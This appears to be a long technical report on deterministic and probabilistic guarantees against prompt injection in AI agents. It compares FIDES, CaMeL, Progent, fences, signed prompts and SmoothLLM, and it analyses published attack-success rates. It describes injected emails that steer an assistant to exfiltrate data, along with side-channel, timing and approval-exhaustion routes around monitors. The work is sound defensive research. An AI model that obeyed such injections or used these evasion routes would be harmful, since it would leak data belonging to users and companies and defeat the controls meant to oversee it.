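A daily limit on outgoing documents holds however clever the attack is, because the software only has to count messages. A deterministic guarantee generalises this kind of promise. It claims that for every input the adversary model allows, no run of the system contains the security event, provided that listed assumptions hold. Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the allowed inputs, $E$ for the event and $A_1,\dots,A_n$ for the assumptions:

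$$A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n \;\Rightarrow\; E(r) \text{ is false for every } a \in \mathcal{A} \text{ and every } r \in \mathrm{Runs}(a).$$

$\mathrm{Runs}(a)$ contains every run that the system could produce on input $a$, whatever words the model generates. The claim therefore involves no probability, and one counterexample refutes it. For relative security and other events that compare runs, the claim is about pairs of runs.

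The guarantee covers the policy as written. If an employee mistakenly adds a competitor to the price list's permitted readers, the assistant can send the competitor the price list without violating the guarantee.

Several designs aim at guarantees of this form, and we can compare them using one example. An employee asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's email and send the summary to the purchasing manager. The email contains an instruction to send the internal price list to an outside address. We assume, as in the specialist's adversary statement, that the model follows every instruction in its input.

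### The reference monitor

All of these designs contain some version of a reference monitor, a component outside the model that checks every action against a policy. The idea comes from a 1972 report by James Anderson for the US Air Force. Narisetty and colleagues list the monitor's three requirements: the system must always invoke it, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify.

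In the example, the model reads the injected line, finds the price list and issues a request to send it to an outside address. The monitor checks that address against the price list's permitted readers and blocks the request because the address isn't among them, without having to determine whether the email contained an attack.

Each requirement can fail in practice. If the employee's mail program loads images from outside addresses, data can leave without passing through the monitor, as in EchoLeak. If the assistant can edit the lists of permitted readers, an injection can change the policy. If the monitor asks a second language model whether a message looks confidential, nobody can verify its answers, and an attacker can try to inject instructions into that model too.

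A simple monitor can also miss data that the model copies as text. It recognises the price list as an attachment, but not the same prices in the body of a message. To catch those, it needs a record of which data went into the message.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, which keeps such a record. Information-flow control means attaching labels to data and carrying them along to everything derived from that data. A FIDES label has two parts. One records whether the data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the other records who may read it. When the software combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both may read the result. For text based on both the supplier's email and the price list, this gives

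$$(\mathrm{U}, \{\text{staff}, \text{supplier}\}) \sqcup (\mathrm{T}, \{\text{staff}\}) = (\mathrm{U}, \{\text{staff}\}).$$

The monitor can then enforce two rules. The trusted-action rule permits a consequential tool call only if the decision to make it arose from trusted data. The permitted-flow rule permits data to be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it. If the monitor enforces only the permitted-flow rule, an injection can still trigger messages, but only to recipients who were already allowed to read the contents.

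An ordinary agent does badly under the trusted-action rule. Once the supplier's email is in its context, the whole context counts as untrusted, so the monitor blocks the attacker's message and also the summary that the employee wanted. FIDES avoids this by keeping the email out of the context:

1. The planner, the model that chooses the tool calls, requests the email. FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
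2. The planner asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable. FIDES stores the summary in another variable and labels it untrusted.
3. The planner requests a message to the purchasing manager, with the summary variable as its body.
4. The monitor checks the call. The decision to send and the choice of recipient came from a context that held only trusted text. The body is untrusted, which the policy allows for a message body, and the manager may read it.

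The injected line reaches only the quarantined model. It can distort the summary, but it can't add a recipient or request the price list. The variables come from the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. Costa and colleagues refine this pattern by hiding a result from the planner only when showing it would make the context's label more restrictive.

Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of label tracking satisfies a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. It rules out copying secret data into a place the attacker can see, but it doesn't cover what the attacker can infer from which calls the agent makes. Covering those inferences too would amount to noninterference, which Costa and colleagues, like Dongol, consider too restrictive.

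### CaMeL: a plan fixed in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, also separates a planner from a quarantined model, but it fixes the plan before either model reads the email. In the example, the planner receives only the employee's request and writes a short program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model summarise it, and sends the result to the purchasing manager. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tags each value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks those tags before each tool call.

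The injected line arrives after the program is complete, so it can't add a step, but it can still change the summary. Fixing the program in advance also makes the agent less flexible. According to Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas the planner in FIDES can read a variable, but doing so makes its context untrusted.

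### Progent: rules for each call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and puts a rule checker between it and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a tool depending on the call's arguments, and the checker blocks any call that no rule covers. For the employee's request, the rules might allow reading that one email and sending mail only to the purchasing manager. The agent reads the whole email, obeys the injected line and tries to email the outside address. The checker blocks the call and returns an error message, after which the agent can continue with the summary.

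A language model writes these rules from the user's request, because nobody could write them by hand for every task. The model may also propose changes to the rules as the agent learns more. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in a colleague's email, and only the email reveals which tools the agent needs. An attacker could exploit such rule changes to obtain new permissions.

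Progent therefore compares each proposed policy $P'$ with the current policy $P$. Write $A(P)$ for the set of tool calls that $P$ allows. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, checks whether

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

A change that only removes permissions takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval from a person or from a setting that the user chose beforehand. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals. In their AgentDojo tests, 6% of the proposed changes needed approval.

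Narisetty and colleagues point out that Progent checks the arguments of a call without tracking where their contents came from. Suppose the employee had asked for a reply to the supplier, and the rules also allowed document searches. An injection could put the price list into the reply, and Progent would allow the reply because the recipient is correct. FIDES would block it under the permitted-flow rule, because the supplier is not allowed to read the price list.

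The table gives the results on AgentDojo. The figures for CaMeL come from Narisetty and colleagues' survey.

| Design | What the injected line can still affect | Reported security | Reported utility or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | The wording of the summary | No successful attacks with suitable policies | 8% more tasks than a basic labelled agent under the same enforcement with GPT-4o, 16% more with o1 |
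| CaMeL | The wording of the summary | No successful attacks within its threat model | 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% undefended; about 2.8 times the tokens |
| Progent | The summary, and any call that the rules allow | Attack success falls from 39.9% to 1.0% | Shi and colleagues report that utility is maintained |

These figures use different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the designs. They also come from fixed attacks. The evidence for the guarantee is the argument about the mechanism, though a benchmark can reveal a faulty implementation or a badly written policy. The policy matters a great deal for FIDES. When Costa and colleagues tested it with the checks switched off, practical attacks succeeded against it, as they did against every other agent they tested.

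Progent's remaining 1.0% attack success rate doesn't contradict monotonic confinement, because Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by approving every requested expansion, and an attack can also succeed through calls that the rules already allow. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

### The fence theorem

Dongol proves a guarantee for a simpler mechanism, the fence, which withdraws a fixed set of tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. In the motivating example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. An attacker's email contains an instruction to fetch a web page whose address includes the account number, which would reveal the number to the server. With a fence, reading the email removes the fetch tool, so the monitor denies the injected request.

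Let $R$ be the set of tools that the fence withdraws. By the theorem, the agent is relatively secure if injected instructions can call only tools in $R$ and nothing restores those tools. This holds for every plan, even if the attacker chooses which texts the model treats as instructions and at which steps it obeys them.

The proof compares the real agent with a reference agent that never obeys untrusted content. Before the first untrusted read, the two behave identically because there is no untrusted content to obey. From that read onwards, the monitor denies every injected request the real agent makes. A denied request has no visible effect, so the reference agent can match it by waiting. Each of the plan's own steps gets the same response in both agents. Every run of the real agent therefore has a matching run of the reference agent with the same secrets, emails and visible messages.

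This argument needs several conditions:

- Each injection makes a single call. An injected program could instead overwrite a variable that the plan sends later, which would leak data without any forbidden call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It can't decide whether to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's responses, although a call's arguments may contain secrets. An agent that tries something else after a refusal, as Progent encourages, may not meet this condition.
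- The attacker sees the contents and order of messages, but not their timing. The theorem also compares only runs in which equally many messages arrive between reads.
- The fence stays up. In one of Dongol's agents, each day's report restores the send tool while the previous email is still in the context, so the model can obey the old email and leak the new report. The tools may return only with a fresh model session.

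The theorem also rests on seven assumptions about the software that runs the agent. The table applies them to the email assistant.

| Assumption | Requirement | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | Ordinary software runs the plan | The model chooses each step as it goes |
| Complete mediation | The monitor decides every call and untrusted read, one at a time | The agent also uses a browser that the monitor doesn't control |
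| Mediated reads | Untrusted text enters the context only after the monitor allows the read | The software loads new mail into the context at the start |
| Silent denials | A refused call has no effect the attacker can see | The sender gets an automatic error notice |
| Limited observation | The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | Displaying the summary loads an image from the attacker's server |
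| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted text | Saved notes carry over |
| Trusted channels | The attacker can't write to sources that count as trusted | A "trusted" calendar accepts invitations from outsiders |

The email assistant as currently built does not meet the first assumption, because its model chooses each tool call. The company would have to redesign the assistant around a fixed plan before it could use the theorem.

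Dongol used Claude Code to help write the proofs and checked them with the proof assistant Isabelle, in a development of about 31,600 lines. Isabelle's check gives good reason to trust that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but it doesn't cover whether the deployed software matches those definitions. Engineers have to check that themselves, and again whenever they change the tools. In Dongol's summariser, for example, the inbox and the fetch tool are each secure alone but leak when combined.

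Removing a tool can also make an agent relatively insecure. Suppose the plan sends the attacker a secret by design, and an injection leaks the same secret through a web address. The agent counts as secure while the send tool is available, because the reference agent reveals the secret too. Without the send tool, the reference agent no longer reveals it, so the leak becomes a violation.

A fence also reduces utility. If it withdraws the send tool, the email assistant can't answer the email it has just read. Relative security doesn't measure this loss because the reference agent loses the tool too. The fence suits tasks such as summarising or filing, where the agent doesn't need to contact anyone afterwards.

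### Where the fence goes

The fence can rise automatically when the agent reads untrusted text, or the plan can raise it with an explicit lock. With a lock, the order of steps matters. Dongol compares three plans that contain the same steps.

| Plan | Order of steps | What an injection can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | Read the email, read the secret, lock | The secret, between reading it and locking |
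| Middle Fence | Read the email, lock, read the secret | Private data already in memory, before the lock |
| Early Fence | Lock, read the email, read the secret | Nothing, if each injection is a single call |

In Middle Fence, the agent locks before it reads the secret, but this doesn't protect secrets it already holds. An assistant may have a reset code in memory from an earlier task, and an attacker can request it through the injected email. The lock therefore has to come before the first untrusted read, even when the plan hasn't yet opened anything confidential.

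### Approving a tool or an exact call

An approval lets the assistant act after reading untrusted text, so it can restore some of the utility that a fence removes. It must be narrower than permission for any use of the send tool, because otherwise an injected message can use it up before Alice's own reply does, as in the earlier example.

If the approval covers the exact message, the monitor allows only the text that Alice saw. It refuses an injected message with different contents and keeps the approval for the real reply. Dongol proves that this is relatively secure against an attacker who doesn't see timing, provided that injections can only make the model send messages and the model doesn't follow them forever.

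A small leak remains if the attacker sees timing. An injection can ask the assistant to send a private value. If the value differs from Alice's reply, the monitor denies the request and her reply goes out at its planned step. If the two are identical, the injected call goes through one step early. The attacker receives the same message in both cases, but its timing reveals whether the private value equals the reply. This will rarely matter, but under the specialist's statement the attacker observes timing, so a guarantee against the specialist has to explicitly exclude this leak or prevent it.

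Approving a tool is like setting a limit of one message, and higher limits have the same weakness. A limit of three documents a day caps the number an attacker can steal, but the attacker's requests may use up the limit before the company's own requests do. In one of Dongol's agents, the plan sends its only permitted message before it reads any email, so an injection in an email cannot send another.

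### What the guarantees leave open

None of these mechanisms prevents misleading text, such as a distorted summary. CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude such harms, according to Narisetty and colleagues. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on text output and attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as a product page that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product. The purchase is a legitimate action, so no rule about permitted calls can stop it.

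Leaks through side channels are harder to prevent than direct copying. One of Dongol's agents is allowed to fetch a newsletter but no other web page. An attacker injects an instruction to fetch the newsletter if a secret is 0 and the attacker's page otherwise. The monitor allows the newsletter and blocks the attacker's page, so an attacker who can see whether a fetch took place learns whether the secret is 0. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to prevent such leaks by also tagging values with the conditions that influenced them, but Dongol models only CaMeL's normal mode.

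The guarantee assumes that labels are correct, so a wrong label defeats the guard even though the proof is still correct. If the software marks a supplier's attachment in a shared folder as trusted, FIDES shows it to the planner, and the monitor treats whatever the planner does next as what the employee wants.

When a model writes the initial policy, Progent's solver can't detect whether the policy is too broad, because it only compares new policies with the current one. Shi and colleagues argue that the model sees only trusted text when it writes the initial policy. This prevents the attacker from influencing the policy, but the model can still make ordinary mistakes. With the initial policy alone, 2.5% of AgentDojo attacks still succeeded. For rules that must always hold, Progent lets an organisation write a generic policy by hand, and generated policies can't override its prohibitions.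 The company could put its ban on sending price lists to outsiders in this generic policy.

The most difficult gap is in tasks where untrusted content has to determine the action. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one response would complete it whatever the tools return. Forwarding an email is data-independent because the planner never needs to know what the email says. "Add it to my calendar if it is a meeting request" is data-dependent because someone or something has to read the email before the next step. Narisetty and colleagues consider data-dependent tasks the deepest open problem for these designs because no one has a principled account of which ones can be made secure.

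FIDES partly solves this by limiting how much the untrusted content can express. The planner can require the quarantined model to answer yes or no, or to pick an item from a fixed list. FIDES records the answer's type in the label attached to the answer, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text where it would reject free text.

The email assistant could answer questions about delivery dates this way. The quarantined model reads the customer's email and returns one of that customer's open orders or "other". Ordinary software looks up the date and sends it in a standard reply to the customer's address on file. With five open orders, there are six possible answers, so the email controls at most $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits. At worst, an injection can select the wrong order from the customer's own list or send a routine question to an employee.

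But the number of bits doesn't measure the damage, since a single "yes" could approve a payment. If a policy accepts short answers from untrusted text, someone has to check that every possible answer leads to an acceptable action. When the answers are too varied to check, the remaining option is to ask a person.

### Signed prompts and a claim of 100% detection

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose cryptographic signatures as a basis for guarantees. They report 100% detection, no false positives and 1.8% overhead across six attack categories, which they call exhaustive. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, and their system builds on the MACAW platform.

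The agent signs every prompt, including those it derives from earlier ones. Each derived prompt carries its parent's signature, the user's original request and a policy. The new policy allows only what the parent's policy, the tool's policy and the organisation's policy all allow, and it inherits every prohibition. A hash chain protects the agent's history:

$$H_{n+1} = \mathrm{SHA256}(H_n \,\|\, \sigma \,\|\, \mathit{result}),$$

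where $\sigma$ is the signature on a tool request and $\mathit{result}$ is what the tool returned. Anyone who later alters a result changes the hash, which exposes the tampering.

In the running example, the assistant fetches the supplier's email through a properly signed request. The email, including its injected line, enters the chain as a genuine result. The model follows the line and derives a new prompt to send the price list to the outside address, and the agent signs it with its own key. All the signatures are valid, but they prove only where each prompt came from and that nobody changed it afterwards, not that it is harmless. Only the policy can stop the message, and only if someone has forbidden sending the price list to that address.

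In Rajagopalan and Rao's examples, attacks fail mainly because of the policy. An injected request for a file called "credentials.txt" fails because the policy forbids anything with "credential" in its name. The same attack on a file called "prices.xlsx" would succeed unless another rule covered it. They describe incorrect policies as "garbage in, garbage out" and acknowledge that their signatures don't verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions.

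The 100% figure has little support. The paper describes one representative attack for each of the six categories, doesn't state how many attempts the figure covers, and defers the full evaluation to a later version. The defence against reworded attacks is a language model that scores how far a request has drifted from the user's original intent. Rajagopalan and Rao classify this layer as advisory. They call its score deterministic, which would make it repeatable but not necessarily correct.

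Their theorems support a narrower guarantee, similar to Progent's. A derived prompt can't use a resource that the original policy forbids, as long as the signing keys are safe, every tool call passes an enforcement point, and the policy names the resource. A company could include this guarantee in a specification, but couldn't infer from it that the system detects every attack.

### Counting interruptions instead of lost tasks

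In most comparisons, agents with deterministic guards appear to complete fewer tasks. Kolluri and colleagues cite reductions of up to 30% in completed AgentDojo tasks, but they argue such comparisons are unfair. The guarded agent has to finish without help, and any call that violates the policy makes the task fail. The unguarded agent may take any action without asking, although real products often make users approve risky actions. Most of these researchers work at Microsoft, and several helped build FIDES.

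They propose measuring autonomy instead, meaning how much an agent can do safely without asking a person. Let $\tau_i$ be the agent's run on task $i$, and let $v(\tau_i)$ be the number of its tool calls that don't comply with the policy and therefore need human approval. For $n$ tasks,

$$\text{HITL load} = \sum_{i\,\text{completed}} v(\tau_i), \qquad \mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{number of completed tasks with } v(\tau_i) \le k}{n}.$$

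HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate". Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, completing six without approval, two with one approval each and one with three, and failing the last. Its TCR@0 is 60%, its TCR@1 is 80% and its TCR@3 is 90%, and its HITL load is 5. Earlier papers compared the guarded agent's TCR@0 with the unguarded agent's completion rate under unlimited approvals.

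On AgentDojo, basic label tracking reduced the HITL load by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the completion rate. Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner is given the labels and policies so that it can try to avoid violations. Prudentia improved TCR@0 by up to 9% over FIDES and reduced the HITL load by a factor of up to 1.9. On WASP, a benchmark in which every task is data-independent, it needed no approvals.

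Prudentia avoids some interruptions by asking the user to endorse data rather than approve each action. Suppose an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the email as untrusted text, the user has to approve ten calls. Prudentia can instead ask the user to endorse the email, which relabels it as trusted, and then carry out all ten actions after one interruption.

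The metric counts this as a clear improvement, but the single question is riskier. Someone who endorses the email without noticing an injected line gives that line the authority of their own request, whereas approving exact calls gives them another chance to notice when the assistant asks to send the price list. Kolluri and colleagues measure the load on harmless tasks and assume that the person approves every necessary call, so the metric doesn't show how often people would approve an attack. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, people usually approved the attack.

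The email assistant's specification could therefore limit human-in-the-loop (HITL) decisions to ten a day, the number an employee can make carefully. It should allow endorsement only for short texts that the employee has read in full, and require approval of the exact message whenever a document leaves the company.

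## Probabilistic guarantees: what the probability refers to and how to bound it

Suppose a vendor promises that at most 1% of attacks on the email assistant will succeed. Nobody can check this promise until the vendor explains what varies from one case to the next. For a prompt-injection guard there are four possibilities, and a 1% rate means something different under each.

### Four sources of randomness

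| Source | What a 1% rate means | What the attacker can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's sampling | The same email works about once in 100 sends | Send it again |
| Secret randomness in the guard | The guard's random choice lets an email through about once in 100 sends | Send it again, or find a text for which the choice doesn't matter |
| A distribution of attacks | One email in 100 works, perhaps every time | Find that email |
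| Uncertainty of the estimate | The true rate may be higher than the measured one | Nothing, but the company may be relying on a lucky test |

A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so the same attack can fail on one run and succeed on the next. Some guards also make random choices, such as which markers to put around an email. Because the defender controls how those choices are made, they could in principle limit the success even of attackers that nobody has tested against.

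Most published rates average over a collection of attack texts and the tasks in which the model encounters them. As with the payload sent to 10,000 mailboxes, the average doesn't show whether every text works occasionally or a few work every time.

The estimate is uncertain because the number of trials is limited. A guard that fails against 1% of attacks still has a 37% chance of stopping all of 100 independent attacks.

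### A complete form of words

A probabilistic guarantee that someone can check has roughly this form:

> For tasks of type T, an attacker of class A who makes up to k attempts causes event E with probability at most p, taken over the named sources of randomness. The evidence supports this at confidence c, for one version of the model and the guard.

For the email assistant and the opportunist, the company might write: "When employees make their usual requests, an opportunist who sends up to 10 prewritten emails gets a document sent to someone not on its list in at most 1% of cases. The cases differ in the request, the emails and the model's sampling. Tests of the deployed model and guard support this at 95% confidence."

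The 1% applies to all ten emails together. If it applied to each email separately, the opportunist could succeed in almost 10% of cases. The percentage p concerns the attacks, whereas c concerns the test. For a given test result, a company that wants more confidence has to accept a higher p.

### How much a clean test proves

If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no successes in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean test, the tester can reject every rate for which this probability is below 5%. The upper bound at confidence $c$ is therefore

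$$p_U = 1-(1-c)^{1/n}.$$

With 300 clean trials and 95% confidence, this gives a bound of 0.99%. The 95% bound is approximately $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the bound for the same 300 trials rises to 1.5%.

When some attacks succeed, the tester can use the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound. For $x$ successes in $n$ trials, it is the value $p_U$ that solves

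$$\sum_{i=0}^{x} \binom{n}{i}\, p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 1-c.$$

One success in 300 trials is a measured rate of 0.33%, but the bound is 1.57%.

The example company receives five attacks a day, so a 1% success rate would mean about 18 successful attacks a year, and 0.1% would mean about two. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995 independent trials if no attack succeeds, or about 4,740 if one does.

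These numbers are valid only if the tester sets the number of trials beforehand and reports every test. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a guard, each with a true failure rate of 1%, in 300 independent trials per version. There is a 63% chance that at least one version passes every trial, and the developer could then publish only that result.

The tester also has to decide what counts as one trial. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety report from July 2026, reports a test in 129 browser environments with ten attack attempts in each. With auto mode on, none succeeded. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the bound would be 0.23%. But ten attempts in one environment share the same task, so they will often fail for the same reason. Counting each environment as one trial is safer, and gives a bound of 2.3% on the probability of at least one success in ten attempts. Even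 this assumes that the environments are a random sample of the ones users encounter, but Anthropic curated them and chose ones in which the model always sees the attack.

### Attackers who learn from failure

The binomial formula applies only if every trial has the same chance of success. An adaptive attacker violates this condition by using the first 299 failures to choose the 300th attempt. Even after 300 failures, the attacker's next attempt could succeed, and so could every later copy of it.

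The tester can get around this by counting a whole campaign as one trial. They start the attacker afresh on a new task, let it use its full budget, and record only whether the security event occurred. After 300 campaigns without the event, the 1% bound applies to this attacker with this budget. The bound requires independent campaigns, so the attacker must not carry notes from one to the next.

Running 300 campaigns takes 3,000 emails for the opportunist and 30 million tries for the specialist, who has 100,000 tries per campaign on a private copy. If the company can run only 30 specialist campaigns and all of them fail, the bound is 9.5%.

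Neither bound covers an attacker whom the company hasn't tested. A tester can sample tasks at random, but not attacks that nobody has invented yet. Willison (2026) says that 6,000 attempts, all of which failed, guarantee nothing against someone with a more sophisticated approach. If those attempts had been independent, they would have put the success rate below 0.05%, but only for attempts of the same kind. For most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, the reported success rate of weaker attacks had been near zero.

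A guarantee for a whole class of attackers needs an argument that the tested attacker is about as strong as any in the class. That argument depends on judgement about what attackers can do, and running more trials with the same attacker won't strengthen it.

### Success over repeated attempts

It is tempting to measure the success rate of a single attempt and calculate the rest. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

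$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Extrapolating from a single-attempt success rate as if attempts were independent can be misleading. Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) on its Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, a set of attacks from a public contest that had worked on several models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100. If attempts were independent, the single-attempt rate would imply 38% at ten attempts and 99% at 100.

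Narisetty and colleagues mistakenly cite the same figures as results for coding agents. The coding results in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 come from Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. When Opus 4.5 used extended thinking, meaning it reasoned before answering, Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200, where the formula would predict 45%.

In both tests the formula overestimates success because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Let $p_j$ be the success rate of one attempt in scenario $j$, and $\bar p$ the average over scenarios. If attempts within a scenario are independent, the success rate at $k$ attempts is the average of $1-(1-p_j)^k$. This function flattens as $p_j$ grows, so

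$$\mathbb{E}_j\big[1-(1-p_j)^k\big] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k,$$

and the two sides are equal for $k>1$ only if every scenario is equally difficult.

The ART results are close to those of a simple mixture in which attempts succeed 8% of the time in 60% of scenarios and never in the other 40%. Under this mixture, the success rate is 4.8% at one attempt, 34% at ten and 60% at 100. Other mixtures would fit about as well, so the results don't show that 40% of scenarios are safe. But if this mixture were correct, an attacker who knew which scenarios were vulnerable would succeed within ten attempts 57% of the time, compared with an average of 34% across all scenarios.

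Claude Opus 5's computer-use results are an extreme case of an average hiding differences between scenarios. With extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and succeeded in 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%). All 15 successes occurred in one scenario, where the success rate was 7.5%. A specification should therefore include the success rate in the worst scenario as well as the average.

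An attacker who learns has the opposite effect on the rate, because later attempts are better than earlier ones, so the formula can underestimate success. The company therefore has to measure the rate at the number of attempts it cares about and can't calculate it from the rate at one attempt.

Narisetty and colleagues argue that a defence that is almost certain to fail after enough attempts reduces incidents but doesn't bound them. This is correct if the number of attempts is unlimited. If something outside the model limits the number, such as a rule that blocks a sender after ten suspicious emails, the company can state a bound for ten attempts. The limit must count all of an attacker's attempts, even from different addresses, which is difficult, and it doesn't restrict attempts on a private copy.

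### Published rates in 2026

By mid-2026, Claude models had been at or near the best possible score on the ART benchmark for several releases, so it was no longer useful for comparing them. Anthropic replaced it with Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which builds on a competition in which 464 people made over 272,000 attacks on 13 models (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). The IPI benchmark has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models.

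The table compares the published rates with those predicted if attempts were independent. The Claude results are for extended thinking. "Probes" are filters that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | ART | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 | 38%, 99% |
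| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Shade, coding | 0.3% | 10.0% at 200 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | IPI | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | IPI | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Shade, coding | 0.56% | 32.5% at 200 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 with probes (2026) | Shade, coding | 0.18% | 10.0% at 200 | 30% |

In the 2026 Shade tests, the one-attempt figure is the share of all attempts that succeeded.

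A change in the attacker probably explains why Opus 5 appears easier to attack than Opus 4.5 in the coding results. Gray Swan designed Shade to keep improving, and for the 2026 test it optimised the attacker against earlier models on the same 40 scenarios. The same attacker succeeded in 23 of the 40 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in 13 against Opus 5. Rates from different system cards can't be compared unless the attacker is the same.

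How far the coding result generalises also depends on the attacker. Gray Swan trained the attacker on earlier models and then transferred it to Opus 5, so it had not fully adapted to Opus 5. In the computer-use test, by contrast, the attacker optimised directly against the test cases. Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the target deployment and risk detection if they try repeatedly. That assumption is reasonable for the opportunist but not for the specialist, who can practise on a private copy.

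With so few scenarios, the uncertainty is large. Four successes in 40 scenarios give an upper bound of 21% at 95% confidence, and one in 14 gives about 30%. For Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, the probes reduced the share of coding attempts that succeeded from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. The probes are unlikely to have helped the attacker, and this increase could easily be due to chance.

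Attack success rates also depend on how the agent works. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 injection attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. Within 200 attempts, the rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. A company that deployed an agent to operate a graphical interface would learn almost nothing from the coding result. None of these tests measures the example company's email assistant, although the IPI benchmark's tool-use scenarios are probably the closest.

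Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), the smaller Haiku 5.5 largely matches Anthropic's frontier models in the adaptive tests but is weaker than Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in graphical computer use.

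Some developers don't publish enough to complete the statement above. VentureBeat compared safety documents from around May 2026 and found that Anthropic gave rates for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks for GPT-5.5, and Google gave no injection results for Gemini 3.x. Kurakin and colleagues have since reported results for newer Gemini models at stated budgets.

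### SmoothLLM and the stability of an attack

All the rates so far come from testing particular attacks. A guard that makes secret random choices seems to offer something better, because the defender can calculate the probabilities of those choices.

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses this idea against jailbreaks. Many automated jailbreaks add a string of odd characters to a harmful request, and small changes to that string often break them. SmoothLLM therefore works as follows:

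1. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt and randomly changes a share $q$ of the characters in each.
2. It runs the model on every copy and uses a classifier to check which responses are jailbroken.
3. It takes a majority vote and returns one of the responses that agree with the majority.

The original certificate, the proof that the defence works, assumes that the attack string is k-unstable, meaning that it always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attack's success rate fell roughly exponentially as they changed more characters, but it didn't drop to zero.

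They replace the assumption with a weaker one, called $(k,\varepsilon)$-instability. Once at least $k$ characters of the attack string have changed, the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Let the whole prompt have $m$ characters, of which $s$ belong to the attack string. Let SmoothLLM change $r$ characters in each copy, and let $X$ be the number of those changes that fall within the attack string. The probability $\alpha$ that one copy is safe then satisfies

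$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr[X\ge k], \qquad \text{where} \qquad \Pr[X=j]=\binom{s}{j}\binom{m-s}{r-j}\bigg/\binom{m}{r}.$$

The majority vote succeeds if at least half of the copies are safe, which has probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked case, a company wants to stop at least 95% of attacks of this type. The prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character attack string, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy. From measurements on Llama 2, they set $k=6$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, and they recommend ten copies. At least six changes fall within the attack string 97.8% of the time, so $\alpha$ is at least $0.978 \times 0.95 \approx 0.929$. The formula then gives a failure probability of about 2 in 100,000, well below the 5% the company would accept.

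The vote produces this tiny number because $\alpha$ is well above one half. When $\alpha$ is below one half, voting makes the defence less likely to succeed. If an attacker finds a text that still works on 60% of the altered copies, the lower bound on $\alpha$ falls to 0.39, and the guaranteed success of the defence falls from more than 99.99% to about 34%.

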